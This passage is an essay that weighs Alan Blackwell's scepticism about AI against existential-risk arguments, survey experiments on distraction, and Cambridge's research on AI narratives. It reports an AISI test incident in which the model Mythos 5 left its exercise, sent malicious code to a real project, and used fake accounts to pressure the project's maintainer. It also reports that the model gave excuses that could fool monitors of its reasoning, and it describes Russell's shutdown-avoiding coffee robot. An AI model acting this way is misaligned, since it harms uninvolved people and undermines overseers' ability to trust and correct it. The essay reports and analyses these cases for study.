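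The agents fall short on understanding. In *You can ask AI to write the code*, Belshaw describes building a working prototype with a client in a few sessions, closer to what the client needs than a vendor's standard product. But somebody has to maintain it, and colleagues may not understand a system that grew out of one person's prompts. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Vibe Coding is a Slot Machine* (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard says that coding with AI often feels like gambling. Voss cites a survey by the security company Aikido in which 69% of organisations had found vulnerabilities that AI-generated code had introduced, and one in five had traced a serious security incident to such code. Aikido sells security software, so it has an interest in the result, but with numbers this high it is hard to believe that people understand what they run.

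Plain English is also a poor substitute for a programming language in one respect: two agents can turn the same request into different programs, each filling in details the user never thought to mention. Someone who needs the agent for every later change also depends on whoever provides it, which recalls the private data centres in Blackwell's satire.

Still, an agent can give its user a program, where a chatbot gives only an answer. The user can read, test and change the program, which is hard to do with the neural network that produced it. This meets Blackwell's aim only if users can follow the program, and accepting any code that runs would defeat it. According to New Books Network, he wants new programming languages as well as fewer AI products. A language designer could help by creating a notation for agents to write in that is simple enough for users to check and correct. Reading such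 a notation would take far less training than writing software from scratch, so Newfield's doubt would matter less.

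## How does his view stand against existential-risk arguments and Cambridge's study of AI narratives?

Blackwell's clearest statement on machines threatening humanity comes at the end of his 2017 paper. He writes that people often hear that computers will soon act on their own initiative and may even threaten humanity by putting "their own interests" ahead of ours. He answers in a single sentence that the intelligent behaviour of machines is only human behaviour reflected back to us. He adds that the usual stories about general AI owe more to science fiction than to cognitive science. According to McCarty, *Moral Codes* does not pursue the "utopian or dystopian versions of the Turing Test".

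Critics of existential-risk arguments often combine three claims: that the danger is fictional, that talk of it serves companies, and that it draws attention away from present harms. Blackwell made the first two in 2017. He came close to the third in November 2023, when he responded to Sunak's AI summit by proposing that Britain regulate bullshit instead, but he did not argue there that fear of extinction was drawing attention away from other problems. Each claim needs its own evidence, because companies can profit from a warning that is true, and even a false one might not distract anyone.

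### Must a dangerous machine have interests of its own?

The worry about existential risk has literary ancestors. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, trace it to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world. They think it had moved beyond science fiction by 1951, when Turing warned that we should expect intelligent machines to "take control", but Turing referred his audience to Butler's novel *Erewhon* in the same sentence. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI and human survival, accepts the link to *Frankenstein* and Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and concedes that most thinking on the subject before 2000 was extremely speculative.

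But the modern argument now starts from the objective function, the subject of Blackwell's own paper, rather than from a monster. The score that engineers choose leaves out much of what people care about, because nobody can list all of it. A more capable system finds more ways to raise the score, including some that its designers would have forbidden if they had thought of them. Staying switched on, getting more computing power and stopping people from changing the goal also help with almost any goal. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. People may fail to stop a system that is much more capable than they are.

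This existential-risk argument does not depend on machines being conscious. A chess program can beat nearly everyone without wanting to win in the way a person does. Similarly, Blackwell's aeroplane is dangerous to anyone in its path, even though it will never lay an egg as a bird does.

A sceptic would do better to attack the argument's other assumptions. One is that AI systems will pursue goals over long periods instead of answering a question and stopping. Another is that training will leave them with goals they keep when circumstances change. A third is that skill with software and words would give a machine power over people who own the buildings and can cut off the electricity. The first assumption was easy to attack in 2017, when Blackwell's examples of AI were systems that sorted photographs of fish. It is harder to attack now that companies sell AI agents that work alone on long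 tasks.

### The test that reached the real internet

In July 2026 one of these agents attacked people who had nothing to do with its task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring how well models could carry out cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI deliberately ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

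AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

The institute then investigated whether the model had misunderstood who was part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, replayed the episode in a simulation without internet access. They paused it just before the model submitted the code, then edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of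 scope. But it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The gap between their answers and actions varied with the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

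Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming, on very poor grounds, that the maintainer, a real person, was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers keep such files too. Blackwell complains about the opposite error, in which people mistake software for a character.

He could still say that the machine was reflecting human behaviour. A model trained on human writing can learn about the tricks people use. For example, a group of apparently fake accounts pressed the maintainer of the compression software XZ Utils to hand over more control before someone hid a back door in it, which was discovered in 2024. But this defence undermines the reassurance in his 2017 paper, because human behaviour includes fraud and sabotage, and a machine that only reflected it could still do a lot of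 damage.

The incident shows a capable system pursuing an assigned goal by means that nobody had approved. That is an early step in the standard argument for existential risk, and Blackwell left it out of his answer. But the incident falls far short of showing that AI could cause extinction. The testers had asked for a cyberattack, though on a different target, so the model departed less from its instructions than a shopping assistant would have by launching one. A failed attack on one project also doesn't show whether a future system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

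The investigation also supports his warning about LLM text that looks as if explicit rules had produced it. Järviniemi and colleagues worry that a model's bad excuses can mislead the systems that monitor its written reasoning. They report that in a separate incident at Anthropic, the monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning justified it.

### How sure does a sceptic need to be?

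The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price thinks many people who dismiss existential risk set themselves too easy a test. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk nearer 1 in 100. For AI that might threaten the whole species, he suggests that the most risk anyone should accept is roughly that of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

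Suppose someone is 95% sure that Blackwell is right and the danger is fictional, but thinks there is a 2% chance of catastrophe if he is wrong. The risk is then 5% of 2%, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten thousand times Price's limit. A person can therefore be almost sure that Blackwell is right and still have good reason to want someone working on the problem.

One could object that this reasoning lets anyone demand anything by describing a large enough disaster, however unlikely. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which machine-learning researchers gave a median 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Blackwell might answer that these estimates are poor evidence because the researchers grew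 up with the same films as everyone else. That would be a good reason to distrust the 5% figure, but not to assume that the risk is zero.

Price's principle is less useful for deciding what to do. It gives a reason to pay attention to the risk, but no way to choose between slowing the companies down, testing their models more carefully and designing software along Blackwell's lines.

### Who gains from the warnings?

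In May 2023, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament that September. Bareis and Ackerl argue that the story of catastrophic AI is already shifting power and shaping policy in ways that may be hard to reverse. Grba (2026), an artist and researcher in Belgrade, also argues that speculation about AGI influences research and drives the industry's practices. He sees this speculation as partly opportunistic, in the spirit of the entrepreneurs' slogan "fake it till you make it".

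When a firm warns that its product may become powerful enough to end the world, it also tells investors that the product is powerful, which supports Blackwell's view that AGI stories enrich companies. A 2023 *Nature* editorial similarly complained that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation.

Price objects that attacks on people's motives are mostly irrelevant, unless the motives affect whether the advice is credible. A company's motives do matter when only the company can see the evidence. But the 2026 incident came to light in a government laboratory, and AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. The story of a product that sabotages strangers' work can also hurt sales as well as help them, and a danger can be real even if companies profit from fear of it.

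Some people who expect superintelligence share Blackwell's concern about who controls the software. The futurist blogger dw2 (2025), in *The Oligarch Control Problem*, argues that the few people who will control nearly human-level AI deserve as much attention as the problem of controlling the AI itself. Blackwell also refuses to accept that "nobody did it", and AISI takes a similar view of responsibility. It says test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, which leaves that job with the people who build the environments.

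The remedies can conflict, however. Price and Vold, in *Living with artificial intelligence*, want machines to be ethically as well as cognitively superhuman, and ask whether such machines would end up policing human values. Blackwell wants people to be able to change software on their own terms. If anyone can alter a dangerous model, they can also remove its safeguards, but locking it gives its owner more power. Blackwell says much more about the dangers of locked software than about the danger of people removing safeguards.

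### Do the warnings distract people?

Jecker (2024), a bioethicist, argues explicitly that headlines about existential risk divert attention from immediate threats, including the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and risks. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, two prominent writers on superintelligence, contain "wonderful stories". The scholar thought these stories made the subject easy to talk about, but that they did not show it was the greatest risk.

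Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

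The existential headlines raised concern about existential risk. People's ratings of how capable AI was of causing such a disaster rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could easily be chance. If the warnings were a distraction, concern about immediate harms should have fallen.

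One result pointed the other way. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, so three or four could be expected to look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The larger third study found a small rise of 0.11, which was not significant.

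So there is no consistent sign that warnings about existential risk make people care less about present harms. Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health raised concern about AI more effectively than those about extinction. Campaigners worried about extinction therefore have a practical reason to discuss present harms.

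These studies measure opinion, but the critics are also concerned about institutions. A reader can worry about two problems at once more easily than a parliament can find time to debate both or a foundation can find money to fund both. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure whether the warnings distract institutions, which may happen even though their participants were not distracted. A fair test would compare grants, parliamentary time or newspaper space before and after the warnings of 2023.

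The same work can also address both concerns. Price cites Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argue that decisions about technology today may limit the choices people have later. A rule that lets outsiders inspect a model, for example, could help with both biased decisions and attempts to evade control. *Anticipatory AI Ethics* defends looking ahead as long as people keep to futures they can reasonably understand from present AI and the societies that will use it. By that standard, agents that attack the wrong target are a good subject, but a detailed forecast of what a superintelligence would do in 2100 is not.

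### Hopes, fears and the word "intelligence"

Cave was executive director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge when it began studying AI narratives, meaning stories, fictional or not, about what intelligent machines are and will do. The London Futurist podcast's *Human extinction* introduces Ó hÉigeartaigh as a programme director at the Centre and the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. So the Leverhulme Centre has housed research on both long-term AI risk and the stories that Blackwell thinks inspired fear of that risk.

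The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence says in *AI Narratives* that it started the project with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, to study how people portray AI, what effect this has and what could be learned from how others had communicated new technologies. After a series of workshops, Claire Craig, Cave, Kanta Dihal and colleagues wrote the 2018 report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*. It starts from the idea that people form a shared understanding of a technology through the stories they tell about it, including stories they never spell out.

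Cave and Dihal then examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI gives people much longer lives | Inhumanity: people lose their identity in the process |
| Ease: nobody has to work | Obsolescence: nobody needs the workers |
| Gratification: AI satisfies people's desires | Alienation: people no longer need each other |
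| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: the machines turn on their owners |

The Cambridge researchers argue that control links each pair of hope and fear, because a hope turns into a fear when people lose control of the machine. Musk's "magic genie" belongs with ease, and the threat that Blackwell dismissed in 2017 belongs with uprising. But the scheme also has room for a fear closer to Blackwell's own. Dominance is a hope only for whoever owns the machine, and everyone else might reasonably fear it without expecting an uprising.

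The Centre also surveyed a nationally representative sample of the British public about these eight narratives. Cave and Coughlan's *Scary Robots* reports that 42% of respondents could give a plausible definition of AI, while 25% thought it meant robots. Only two of the narratives, easier lives and longer lives, produced more excitement than concern. Respondents felt that they had no influence over AI's development, and some blamed the power of companies or governments.

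Cave's 2020 paper "The Problem with Intelligence" is closest to Blackwell's view, and Blackwell cites it in "Ethnographic artificial intelligence" (2021). Cave describes how people used claims about intelligence to justify ranking men over women, colonisers over the colonised and white people over others. He suggests that this history still affects AI. People who believe intelligence gives someone the right to rule may expect a more intelligent machine to rule them, and professionals may worry most about machines that threaten their position.

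This explains why the idea of a superintelligent tyrant comes so easily to some people. It is less effective as an objection to the standard argument, which is about a machine's ability to reach a goal, not about whether intelligence gives anyone a right to rule. Cave's own work with Ó hÉigeartaigh treats long-term risks as worth studying.

The Centre's researchers and Blackwell agree that stories affect what people build, but they want to respond differently. The University of Cambridge's *AI narratives* says Dihal and the literary scholar Sarah Dillon aimed to make people around the world aware of the power of these stories. The university's *From Homer to HAL* (2019) quotes the hope that more varied books and films would feed back into research and into the language and data that go into AI systems. This feedback has since become more direct, because LLMs learn from text that includes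 stories about AI.

Blackwell uses the same point about stories to argue for different software. In the notice for a Cambridge lecture on *Moral Codes*, he proposes algorithms that support human flourishing and the desire for meaning instead of financial optimisation. A novelist could help the Centre's project by imagining a less familiar kind of machine, but Blackwell's project needs someone to write a programming language and persuade people to use it.
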